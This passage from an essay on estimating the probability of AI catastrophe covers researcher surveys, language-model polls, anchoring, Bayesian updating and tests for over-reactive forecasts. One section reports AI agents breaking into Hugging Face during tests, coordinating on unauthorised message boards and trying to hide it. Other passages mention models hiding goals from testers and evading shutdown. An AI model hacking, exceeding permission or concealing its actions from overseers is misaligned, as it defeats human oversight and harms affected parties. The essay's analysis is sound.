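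The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his research on superforecasters, is involved in a newer project that uses AI systems instead of human forecasters. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, or AIRO, publishes their forecasts for AI disasters of different sizes, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. The economist Tim Harford described it in the *Financial Times* on 23 September 2026. The AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a tenth of humanity at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050. They gave 8.5 per cent for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050. These numbers are compatible with the human panel's, as one would expect if the systems learned from human forecasters' writing.

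### What language models answer

On 6 November 2026 Kauk, a researcher at the University of Jena, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question word for word, five times each, and averaged each model's answers. The median was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of the models fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

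The models' answers were therefore much closer together than those of the AI researchers of 2023. A small part of the difference arises because each model's figure is an average over several runs, while each researcher answered only once. Judging by how much a model's answers varied between runs, single answers from the models would be spread about a quarter more widely, still much less than the researchers' answers.

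Kauk doubts that the models' answers are independent judgements. Their training data probably included the survey question and its published results, and 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Developers also train models to give answers the developers approve of, which may push the models towards similar, moderate answers. Kauk thinks the figure plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, adjusted by that training.

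Some of the results are harder to explain as simple averaging. After allowing for other differences, a typical model's estimate rose from 7.0 per cent for the cheapest models to 13.2 per cent for the most expensive. If price indicates ability, more capable models give higher estimates, but price is an imperfect measure of ability, and these models may also have learned more of the literature on AI risk. Newer models' estimates were closer together than those of older models, but no higher. Making the models reason for longer barely changed their best guess, although at the maximum setting it raised the top of their stated range by 2.7 percentage points.

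Kauk also asked the models what the primary cause would most likely be if the disaster happened. They chose loss of control over AI in 88 per cent of answers, competition between developers in 10 per cent, and malicious use almost never. But in the Cybernews poll, 37.9 per cent of the researchers considered malicious use the main danger of the next ten years. These results don't contradict each other, because a person can expect misuse to do the most harm soon and still think loss of control is the most likely cause of extinction.

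### Different events and different wording

| Exercise | Outcome | Deadline | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, AI experts (2022) | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, superforecasters (2022) | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI Impacts, AI researchers (2023) | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI Impacts, AI researchers (2024) | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 10% |
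| Panel, AI experts (2026) | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| AIRO, AI forecasters (2026) | AI kills about 10% of people | 2050 | Less than 5% |
| Kauk, language models (2026) | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 10% |

None of these outcomes is the same as the arrival of an unfriendly AI. For example, a war fought with obedient AI weapons could kill a tenth of humanity. The three 10s in the last column agree less closely with Hubinger's "more than 10%" than they seem to, because his event, the death of all humans within a decade, is much narrower than extinction or disempowerment at any time. Someone who shares his estimate should give a higher number for the broader event, unless they think that disempowerment without extinction and extinction after 2036 both have a negligible probability.

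Researchers' answers vary with the wording of the question, even when the outcome is nearly the same. In 2023 AI Impacts asked about extinction or disempowerment in several ways, and the share of researchers above the 10 per cent mark ranged from 41.2 to 51.4 per cent. It is unclear whether that share includes those who answered exactly 10 per cent. Grace and colleagues write "at least" 10 per cent in their abstract, while IFLScience quotes a passage with "greater than". Both can be right only if nobody answered exactly 10, which is unlikely because 10 is a popular round number.

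Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the way the survey framed the question. A direct question about extinction does invite people to consider a scenario they might never have mentioned themselves. In a different study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question, as Portfolio notes. But this doesn't refute the survey, because a person can worry mostly about disinformation and still put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, defended the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), writing that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust it is.

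The largest wording effect appeared in a survey of the general public that accompanied the tournament. People who stated the risk of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who stated it as a percentage. A commenter on the tournament's announcement attributed the gap to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number comes to mind first. Percentages suggest numbers between 1 and 99, while people mostly see odds used for lotteries and other rare events. Another commenter suspected that the examples of very unlikely events mattered more than the format.

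It is unclear how far this applies to experts. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be smaller for experts, because most had already formed a view, and for superforecasters, because they are used to thinking about probabilities. The first commenter agreed but pointed out that a smaller effect could still be large. If the format reduced an expert's answer by a factor of only 1,000, an estimate of 3 per cent would become 0.003 per cent.

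### Who answers

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for its latest survey and received 2,052 responses, about one in ten. If the respondents gave a mean of 18 per cent, and the people who didn't respond would have given a mean of 5 per cent, the mean for everyone invited would be about 6 per cent. If the people who didn't respond were more worried than the respondents, the published figure would be too low. A survey team can check whether response rates varied by country or career stage, but it can't observe the opinions of people who didn't reply.

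The survey invited people who had published in six leading journals and conferences in 2023. The most advanced AI companies now publish less there, so their researchers are probably under-represented. Interviews with company insiders can't easily make up for this. In autumn 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI, released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more. But SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the interviewers approached people through their own contacts, and that those with something to say were more likely to accept. The interviewers admit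 that the group isn't representative.

The tournament had a similar problem. About 42 per cent of its experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One commenter guessed that the experts who signed up were unusually open to unorthodox ideas and therefore to arguments about extinction. Nobody tested this, but the gap between 3 and 0.38 per cent may partly reflect who joined each group, as well as what its members knew.

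People may also answer differently when others can see their names. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a forum post about an earlier poll, suggested that publicity may select for lower estimates and that knowing who runs a survey may affect the answers.

### Published numbers as anchors

Once a figure is well known, it becomes a starting point for later answers. In September 2026, days after Hubinger's post, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade didn't seem unreasonable. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Hinton appears to have been judging a number already in circulation, and he might well have accepted 5 or 20 per cent too. His reply is good evidence that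 he takes the danger seriously, but it does little to support 10 per cent over other figures.

Hubinger's post cannot explain why so many language models answered 10 per cent, because about half of them came out before 5 March 2026 and the newer ones gave similar estimates. Earlier surveys are a more plausible source of the figure, and may have influenced people too, since many of the researchers who answered in December 2024 had probably seen reports of the 2023 results.

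People also change what the numbers mean when they repeat them. On a television programme in Washington State, Aaron Scher of MIRI described the AI Impacts median as roughly a 10 per cent chance that AI "kills us all" if people go on developing it, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). The survey question also covered disempowerment, and it did not specify that development would continue. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "this decade", which makes his deadline years earlier. A survey respondent who remembers only "10 per cent" may apply it to whatever event the survey describes.

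### What agreement can show

Hanania argued that outsiders can usually trust experts who agree, but that AI researchers plainly don't agree. This is a good reason not to treat their median estimate as an established fact. Their disagreement still shows that the evidence they share doesn't settle the question for them. It also makes it hard to claim that researchers as a group consider the danger negligible or disaster nearly certain.

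Close agreement can be less informative than it appears. If people make independent errors, those errors partly cancel out when someone averages the answers. Shared errors remain however many people answer. Suppose *n* people make errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Their average is then only as accurate as that of

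*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent people. With 241 language models and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about two. Nobody knows the real correlation, but models that learned from much the same text probably share many errors. Adding another thousand of them would barely help.

People also make correlated errors. The tournament's superforecasters share training and habits of thought, and many of its experts belonged to the same movement. Agreement within either group therefore shows what such people tend to believe, but it takes outside evidence to tell whether they are right.

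### The missing question about projects

None of these exercises covers which project will build the first powerful AI and how likely that AI is to be unfriendly. The 2026 panel gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress, but not for different developers. Kauk asked about causes, but "loss of control" could happen at any company.

Practical obstacles probably explain much of this. AI Impacts took 21 months to publish its latest results, while the leading model on Epoch AI's index has typically changed every seven weeks, so a question about named companies might be out of date before anyone read the answers. Many of the best-informed people work for one of those companies or for a rival, and outsiders know little about the safety of unreleased systems. The organisers would also need a definition of "unfriendly" that people could apply to a real system, which is harder to judge than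 a number of deaths.

A forecaster needs further assumptions to turn a survey figure into a total probability for all projects. Suppose she accepts the AI Impacts median of 10 per cent and attributes 8 of those percentage points to an unfriendly first AI. If she thinks people would contain such a system half of the time, her probability that the first powerful AI is unfriendly must be 16 per cent.

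Very different races could produce that total. She might think that one careless project has a 40 per cent chance of finishing first and a 40 per cent chance of building an unfriendly AI if it does, while all its rivals are perfectly safe. Or she might think that every project has the same 16 per cent chance of building an unfriendly AI if it finishes first. On the first view, closing the careless project would remove the danger of an unfriendly first AI, but on the second, closing one project would only change who builds the AI.

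## How an estimate should change with new evidence

A forecaster who has settled on a number has to revise it when new evidence arrives. Bayes' rule specifies by how much. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

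Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the first powerful AI will be unfriendly. A company is about to test whether its latest model lies to users. She thinks the model has a 60 per cent chance of failing if the first powerful AI is going to be unfriendly, and a 30 per cent chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio of a failure is therefore 2, so a failure would change her odds to 2 to 9, or a probability of about 18 per cent.

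If the model passes, she has to lower her estimate. A pass has a 40 per cent chance if her claim is true and 70 per cent if it is false, so she multiplies her odds by 4/7, and her estimate falls to 6 per cent.

Both of her percentages for a failure affect how much it changes her estimate. If she thought that models fail this test 60 per cent of the time whether or not the first powerful AI will be unfriendly, her estimate would stay at 10 per cent after a failure, however alarming the failure looked.

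### Expected future belief

Before the test, her probability of a failure is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 33 per cent. The average of her two possible new estimates, weighted by how likely each is, equals her present estimate:

0.33 × 18.2% + 0.67 × 6.0% ≈ 10%.

This happens with any numbers. A claim A can be true together with some evidence E or without it, and the two cases add up to the whole probability of A. By the definition of conditional probability,

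P(A) = P(E) × P(A | E) + P(not E) × P(A | not E).

The left side is what she believes now, and the right side is what she should expect to believe after looking.

Carlsmith applied this rule to AI in the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He had seen people become much more worried when a company released a better model. That reaction makes sense if the improvement surprised them, but if they had expected it, they should have been worried already.

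Under this rule, people can still predict the direction of a change. Someone who is 99 per cent sure who won an election, and is about to read the result in a newspaper, can be 99 per cent sure that her confidence will rise. But it would rise by only one percentage point, which balances the 1 per cent chance of a 99-point fall.

In Carlsmith's main example, a person gives an 80 per cent chance that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". If she saw such a model, she would put the risk of catastrophe at 50 per cent, and otherwise at 10 per cent. Her estimate today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42 per cent. But it is hard to fear a model that doesn't exist yet, so she may imagine that a scary smart GPT-6 would bring her only to 20 per cent, and give 18 per cent today. She would then agree that, if the model turns out scary smart, she will sell for $30 a ticket that pays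 $100 in a catastrophe. When the model does turn out that way, the ticket is worth $50 to her and she has to sell it for $30.

The rule also implies that nobody should give more than a one-in-*x* chance that their probability will ever rise to *x* times its current value. For example, someone whose estimate is 2 per cent should give at most a 10 per cent chance that it will ever reach 20 per cent, because a higher chance would make her expected future estimate higher than 2 per cent.

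This limit is severe for people with tiny estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at one in five million. Someone who shares that estimate can assign at most a one-in-50,000 chance to ever believing that the risk is 1 per cent. If an impressive new model or a paper in *Nature* would raise their estimate that far, they must consider such a model or paper almost impossible. Likewise, someone who is 99.99 per cent sure of doom can assign at most a 1 per cent chance to ever lowering their estimate to 99 per cent.

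Carlsmith also used the rule to criticise his own estimate of 5 per cent, which implied a risk of only 8 per cent once the dangerous kind of system existed. He expected to be much more frightened than an 8 per cent risk would warrant when he faced a machine that was better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. That expectation gave him a reason to raise his estimate before such a machine existed.

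Expecting to be more afraid later is a good reason to raise an estimate now only if the later fear is justified. A person with a phobia of flying can predict that a crash will seem much more likely to her once she is in the air, but she shouldn't raise her estimate at the airport. Carlsmith calls this a matter of judgement. He tends to trust his future self, who will have seen more, and he accepts that he would have to trust that self just as much if it were less afraid.

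Even someone who expects AI to turn out well may predict that she will become more worried for a while. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. A passenger thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after one mile will say so. A waterfall has a 10 per cent chance of being big enough to kill her, so her risk of dying is 8 per cent. She will probably see no sign, and her risk will then rise to 10 per cent. A forecaster who thinks AGI is likely and carries a small risk can expect a similar rise as AGI gets closer, but she can't use this reasoning to justify a jump from 8 to 50 per cent.

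Carlsmith recalled hearing someone say that he would accept empirical evidence as a reason for concern but only theoretical arguments as a reason for comfort. This is inconsistent, because if a bad result would raise an estimate, a good result has to lower it. The two changes can be very different in size, though. Suppose an unfriendly system would usually hide its goals, so that testers have a 5 per cent chance of catching it misbehaving, compared with 1 per cent for a friendly one. If the initial estimate that the system is unfriendly is 10 per cent, catching it misbehaving raises the estimate to 36 per cent, while finding nothing lowers it only to 9.6 per cent. A forecaster can therefore react strongly to bad news and barely to good news, provided that she considers the bad news very unlikely in advance. In this example, its probability is 1.4 per cent.

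### A test for too much movement

An estimate that keeps swinging back and forth can also break the rule. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test for this that works even if nobody knows the right estimate. The test uses the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability, which the paper calls "movement".

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, one after the other, and a spectator keeps track of her probability that both land heads.

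| Result | Her probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four results are equally likely, so her expected movement is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75. In general, if a rational person starts at probability *p* and eventually learns the answer, her expected movement is *p*(1 − *p*). This quantity measures her uncertainty, which is greatest at 50 per cent and zero at 0 or 100. Augenblick and Rabin proved that expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so until she learns the answer, her expected movement can't be more than the uncertainty she started with.

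Suppose a forecaster's probability of unfriendly AI starts at 10 per cent and swings between 10 and 30 per cent as the news changes. Her expected movement, measured as the sum of squared changes in her probability, is at most 0.09. Each swing adds 0.2², or 0.04, so after three swings the total is 0.12, although she still doesn't know the answer.

She may still be rational, because the limit applies to the average over all the ways the news could have gone. A rational forecaster at 10 per cent has up to a one-in-three chance of ever reaching 30. From there, she has up to a seven-in-nine chance of ever returning to 10, because her probability for the opposite claim would have to rise from 70 to 90. The chance of all three swings can therefore be as high as 1/3 × 7/9 × 1/3, or about 9 per cent. Among 100 rational forecasters who follow different questions, about nine could show this pattern,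 and they are the ones people would notice.

A test that has to work for every possible pattern of news is even more cautious. For a single series that starts at 10 per cent, Augenblick and Rabin give a cutoff of 1.64, and it would take more than 40 such swings to exceed it. They also show that a single series can't prove that someone changes their estimate too little. For example, if a candidate will lose an election only by making a blunder, the estimate of his chances should rise in tiny steps for as long as he avoids one.

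The test is more useful when applied to many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin studied more than 3,000 forecasters who answered questions about nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014. The movement in their estimates was 20 per cent higher than the fall in their uncertainty justified, and people whose estimates moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. Prices for sports events on the betting exchange Betfair came close to passing the test after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

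*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) presents evidence from an experiment and market data that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Much of the daily news about AI, such as a slightly better score on a test of ability, is weak evidence about whether the first powerful AI will be unfriendly. Someone who follows this news closely may change her estimate too often, and then change it too little when something important happens.

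### Resilience

Two people can give the same probability but differ in how easily new evidence would change it. Suppose Rosa and Sam each give a 20 per cent chance that a company's next model will fail a safety test. Rosa has tested ten similar models, and two failed. Sam has tested 1,000, and 200 failed. If the next model fails, the failure rate in Rosa's records rises to 3 in 11, or 27 per cent, while the rate in Sam's hardly changes. Sam's estimate is more resilient, meaning that new evidence is likely to change it less.

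A forecaster can report an estimate's resilience beside the number by saying, for example, "12 per cent, but after another week of study I would expect to move by about 5 points." This is more informative than "roughly 10 per cent", which could mean 9 to 11 or 2 to 40. It also lets her give her best guess of 12 without suggesting that it is accurate to the nearest point. She has to name the evidence or the period, because every estimate moves to 0 or 100 per cent once people learn the answer. The two parts of the statement also have to be consistent. If she thinks a week of study would probably take her from 12 per cent to 30, she should already be higher than 12.

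Further research is more worthwhile when an estimate has low resilience, if the results can arrive before the decision. People who publish a p(doom) rarely say how resilient it is. Carlsmith is an exception, because he admitted that his estimate changed with his mood.

### The break-in at Hugging Face as evidence

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests in July 2026. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, independent investigators later found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack on message boards they had set up without permission, and had tried to cover it up.

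Pueyo (2026) asked in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* whether people should now be more worried, because an AI had done what pessimists predicted, or less, because everyone was still alive. Pessimists had long argued that a capable system with almost any goal would cheat, escape and gather power, and part of that had now happened, which is a reason for more worry. But OpenAI may have told the agents to succeed by any means, and if it did, their stealing only information could count as restraint. The Week's *Rogue AI* quotes a similar argument by the journalist Jamie Bartlett, who wrote that the models had simply pursued the task they were given.

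Two careful readers could apply Bayes' rule to the same incident and draw opposite conclusions. Ada and Ben both start with a 10 per cent probability that the first powerful AI will be unfriendly. They split the incident into two parts: the agents' behaviour, and people's discovery of it while the damage was still limited. Each then multiplies their likelihood ratios for the two parts.

| | Ada | Ben |
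|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of the agents' behaviour | 3 | 1.5 |
| Likelihood ratio of the early discovery | 1 | 0.5 |
| Combined likelihood ratio | 3 | 0.75 |
| New probability | 25% | 7.7% |

Ada thinks the agents' behaviour is a sign that present methods produce bad goals, and that people would have noticed such a large attack anyway. Ben thinks a hacking test would lead many systems to misbehave, including ones that could later become friendly. He also thinks unfriendly AI is most likely if failures stay hidden until the systems are too powerful to stop, so an early discovery reassures him.

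Neither of them has made a mistake in arithmetic, and they agree about what happened. This seems to be typical. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the premises behind opinions about AI in podcast interviews. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk rarely disagreed about current facts. They mostly disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, the beliefs that determine a likelihood ratio.

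Further evidence can still test Ben's reasoning, because if failures surface early, investigators should find few that went unnoticed for long. But the July attack was much bigger than people first thought, and The Nation reports that security researchers have linked OpenAI's agents to raids on more than two dozen other sites, which the company had not acknowledged. If these reports persuade Ben that early discovery is nearly as likely in the dangerous case, he might raise his second ratio from 0.5 to 0.9. His estimate would then be 13 per cent, so the incident would have made him slightly more worried after all.

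Counting similar incidents as separate evidence can raise an estimate too much. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own agents, and Meta disclosed one. If Ada applied a ratio of 3 to each of the six incidents, her estimate would rise from 10 to 99 per cent. But companies train and test their agents in similar ways, so after the first incident the others were less surprising. The ratio for each later incident has to be estimated given the earlier ones, and should probably be much closer to 1.

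How much someone's estimate can change also depends on how likely they thought the new evidence was. A person at 10 per cent who had given a 90 per cent chance to an incident like this can't rise above about 11 per cent when it happens. Ada can reach 25 per cent only if she had given it at most a 40 per cent chance. Pessimists who say they expected the break-in therefore can't treat it as a strong reason to become more pessimistic.

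The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta matter for comparing projects. In the race between Birch, Cedar and Elm, the total risk was 19 per cent. If an incident doubles the odds that Birch's system would be unfriendly, and nothing else changes, the total rises to 23 per cent. If it reveals a fault in methods that all three share, and doubles the odds for each, the total rises to 31 per cent. An incident at one company that soon turns out to have parallels elsewhere is closer to the second case, so it would raise the overall estimate a lot without giving much reason to prefer one company to another.

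The economist Joshua Gans had been on the optimistic side and had argued that people should wait for evidence of harm before slowing AI down. On 30 August, Gans (2026) wrote in *It's worse* that the evidence had arrived much faster than he had imagined. Because he was surprised, a large change in his view is reasonable. However, he described the change only in words. Giving his probabilities before and after would have shown how strong he thought the evidence was. For example, a rise from 1 to 10 per cent would imply a likelihood ratio of 11.

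Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as quoted in The Nation. Her percentage compares the severity of the incident with that of a takeover and is not a probability. She also doubted that there would be another warning as clear, because future agents could hide their tracks better and companies could cover up the problem. If she is right, a year without a clear warning would be only weak evidence of safety.

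### How people change their minds

In the 2022 tournament, months of discussion changed few minds. The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller and more intensive debate, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years.

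The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Some of the change came from outside the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

The groups didn't disagree because they misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed that AI would probably surpass human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, with medians of 88 per cent for the worried group and 90 for the sceptics. Their main disagreements were about

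- how long AI would take to become far more capable than people in all relevant fields;
- how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction;
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI;
- how well society would respond to the danger.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely a wider set of very bad outcomes was over the next thousand years, the median answer was 40 per cent among the worried participants and 30 per cent among the sceptics.

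The groups also started from different precedents. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Sceptics tended to distrust long theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the debate thought the result counted against the worried group. The commenter wrote that if an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with a good forecasting record, it is probably not good enough to overcome the general unreliability of long arguments about the future. The commenter added that people who work on AI safety have more reason to be biased, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. Both points are fair, but the superforecasters earned their record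 on short-run questions, and their own arguments did little to persuade the worried group.

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 had a larger effect. Nate Soares gave a short talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky, then discussed objections with a moderator, the physicist Greg Kestin, and took questions. Before and after the event, 89 audience members answered how likely AI is to cause extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares their answers.

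The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, while the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose more because people chose from seven ranges and it jumped from one range to the next. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent moved up and nobody moved down. Of the ten self-described experts, none moved up and two moved down.

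Someone attending a talk with that title can guess which way the speaker will argue. If she expects the talk to leave her more worried on average, she should already be more worried before it starts. The survey doesn't show that the audience broke this rule, because the talk may have been more persuasive than they expected. All 89 people heard the same talk, so their changes are closer to one test of the rule than to 89 separate tests. Kestin and Soares also acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to give higher answers afterwards, although the survey was anonymous.

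Well-informed people changed their estimates less, as Bayes' rule would predict, since they had already heard most of the arguments. But if those arguments had a lasting effect, well-informed people should also have started with higher estimates, and prior knowledge had no significant correlation with estimates before the event. Perhaps the effect wears off, or people later meet counterarguments that cancel it. In either case, some of the newcomers' increase may not last.

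### Choosing what to watch

A forecaster can't follow everything, so it helps to know in advance which evidence would matter most. The institute uses "value of information" to mean how much a person expects the answer to a question to change her estimate of something else. It depends on both the size of the change and its probability.

Expected squared change gives a simple way to measure this. For the forecaster at 10 per cent, learning for certain whether the first powerful AI will be unfriendly would produce an expected squared change of 0.09. The company's test of whether its model lies would produce

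0.33 × 0.082² + 0.67 × 0.040² ≈ 0.0033,

which is about 4 per cent of the maximum. Compare this with a shocking event that would raise her estimate to 90 per cent, but has only a one-in-1,000 chance of happening. Its expected squared change is about 0.0006, so the modest test is worth five times as much attention.

Questions as informative as the test are hard to find. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the participants in the 2023 debate to look for events before 2030 that would change their minds about catastrophe by 2100. At least half of each group had a question that was 5 to 10 per cent as informative as learning whether the catastrophe happens. One of the best questions for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants expected the answer to narrow the gap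 between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Another informative question, for both groups, was whether their own peers would change their minds. Watching peers is reasonable if they have better information, but a group whose members all wait for one another will not react to the evidence.

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried to find better questions with diagrams that start with a final question, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and branch according to whether certain earlier events happen. At each branch, the forecaster gives the probability of the event and her estimate for the final question if the event happens and if it doesn't. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions and asked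 eight superforecasters how the answer to each would affect their own forecasts.

They then compared some of these questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times more informative than those from the websites. The superforecasters would learn most from concrete harm, such as AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response. A well-known bet on whether a machine will pass the Turing test, in which a computer must convince people in conversation that it is human, was less than a twentieth as informative. The worried experts were more interested in whether researchers had aligned AI.

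One of the more informative questions is whether, by 2050, developers will have to try to disable an AI at a cost of more than $5 million after it shows power-seeking behaviour. Such behaviour includes hacking, so the break-in at Hugging Face comes close. Whether it qualifies depends on what OpenAI did to stop the agents and how much that cost. Someone who had written down her two estimates in advance would use the one that matched the answer, and would have less freedom to choose a likelihood ratio that suited what she already believed.

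There is still little evidence for the method. Eight people made most of the forecasts, often quickly, about unlikely events decades away. The scores also depend on people's ability to predict their own reactions, and Carlsmith's essay is largely about how badly people do this. McCaslin and colleagues propose to check this when the questions start to resolve in 2030, by comparing how the forecasters' views actually change to how they predicted their views would change.

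## The objection that the numbers are arbitrary

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to move an estimate, but not where to start. Ada and Ben both started at 10 per cent. If Ada had started at 0.1 per cent, her reading of the Hugging Face break-in would have taken her to 0.3 per cent instead of 25 per cent, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either starting point. Critics therefore call the numbers arbitrary. Some hold that an event that can happen only once has no probability. Others accept that it can have one, but think nobody has good enough grounds to put a figure on the danger from AI.

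### Whether a one-off event has a probability

If an urn contains 400 white balls and 600 black ones, people can check the claim that there is a 40 per cent chance of drawing white. If they keep drawing balls and putting them back, about 40 per cent will be white. They can't check "a 45 per cent chance that people land on Mars before 2050" this way, because the years until 2050 will happen only once. An estimate of 45.11782 per cent would sound ridiculous, though a figure that exact could be correct for an urn. It is therefore fair to ask why 45 per cent is any better.

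Scott Alexander answered this objection in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Nobody objects when engineers who have studied the rockets call a Mars landing by 2050 "very unlikely". But trips to Pluto and the Andromeda Galaxy by 2050 are also very unlikely, and the engineers would soon run out of phrases for the different degrees, while percentages give them a hundred to choose from.

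Like Anissimov's defence in 2010, that only shows that numbers are clearer than words. Alexander has a better argument, about a team of very successful forecasters called Samotsvety. When they give a 17 per cent chance that a president will be impeached, the number is useful. Events to which they give 17 per cent happen about 17 per cent of the time, and other good forecasters arrive at similar figures. An oil trader who relied on the team's numbers would do better in the long run than one who added five points to each. If someone still insists that 17 per cent isn't really the chance of impeachment, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability", provided that people treat it exactly like a probability.

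This is a convincing answer to the general objection, because impeaching a particular president is also a one-off event. But the useful properties come from the team's record on many questions. Alexander then gives a shmrobability of 20 per cent that AI destroys all humans before 2100, and nobody knows how often forecasts of that kind come true. He accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about elections.

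He argues that a probability does not have to show how much its author knows, since readers can ask about the evidence separately. He would give a 0.001 per cent chance that vaccines cause autism, based on dozens of excellent studies, and the same chance that drinking monkey blood causes it, although nobody has ever suggested that it does.

Alexander also thinks that a person who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the chance at 50 per cent. In his view, people find that absurd only because they do know something, for instance that most technologies have not destroyed the world. But the claim about complete ignorance is doubtful. The same person could list three outcomes (extinction, survival under AI control and survival under human control) and give each an equal chance, which would put extinction at 33 per cent. A forecaster therefore needs some knowledge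 to choose a number.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, largely agree with Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities. They doubt that anyone has the knowledge to estimate this one. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argued roughly as follows:

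1. A forecaster can support a probability with past cases, with a theory or with personal judgement.
2. No past cases are similar enough to human extinction through AI.
3. No theory of AI progress and its dangers is reliable enough to calculate the risk.
4. Judgement without cases or a theory is guesswork, and well-informed people's guesses differ by orders of magnitude.
5. The guesses may be too high, because worried people are more likely to enter the field.
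6. A government that restricts people's freedom needs reasons it can defend in public, and an unexplained number is not a reason.

They conclude that governments shouldn't rely on these probabilities, and in particular shouldn't use them to justify restricting AI development. They don't object to the forecasts as an academic activity or as a help to private companies.

### Past cases and theories

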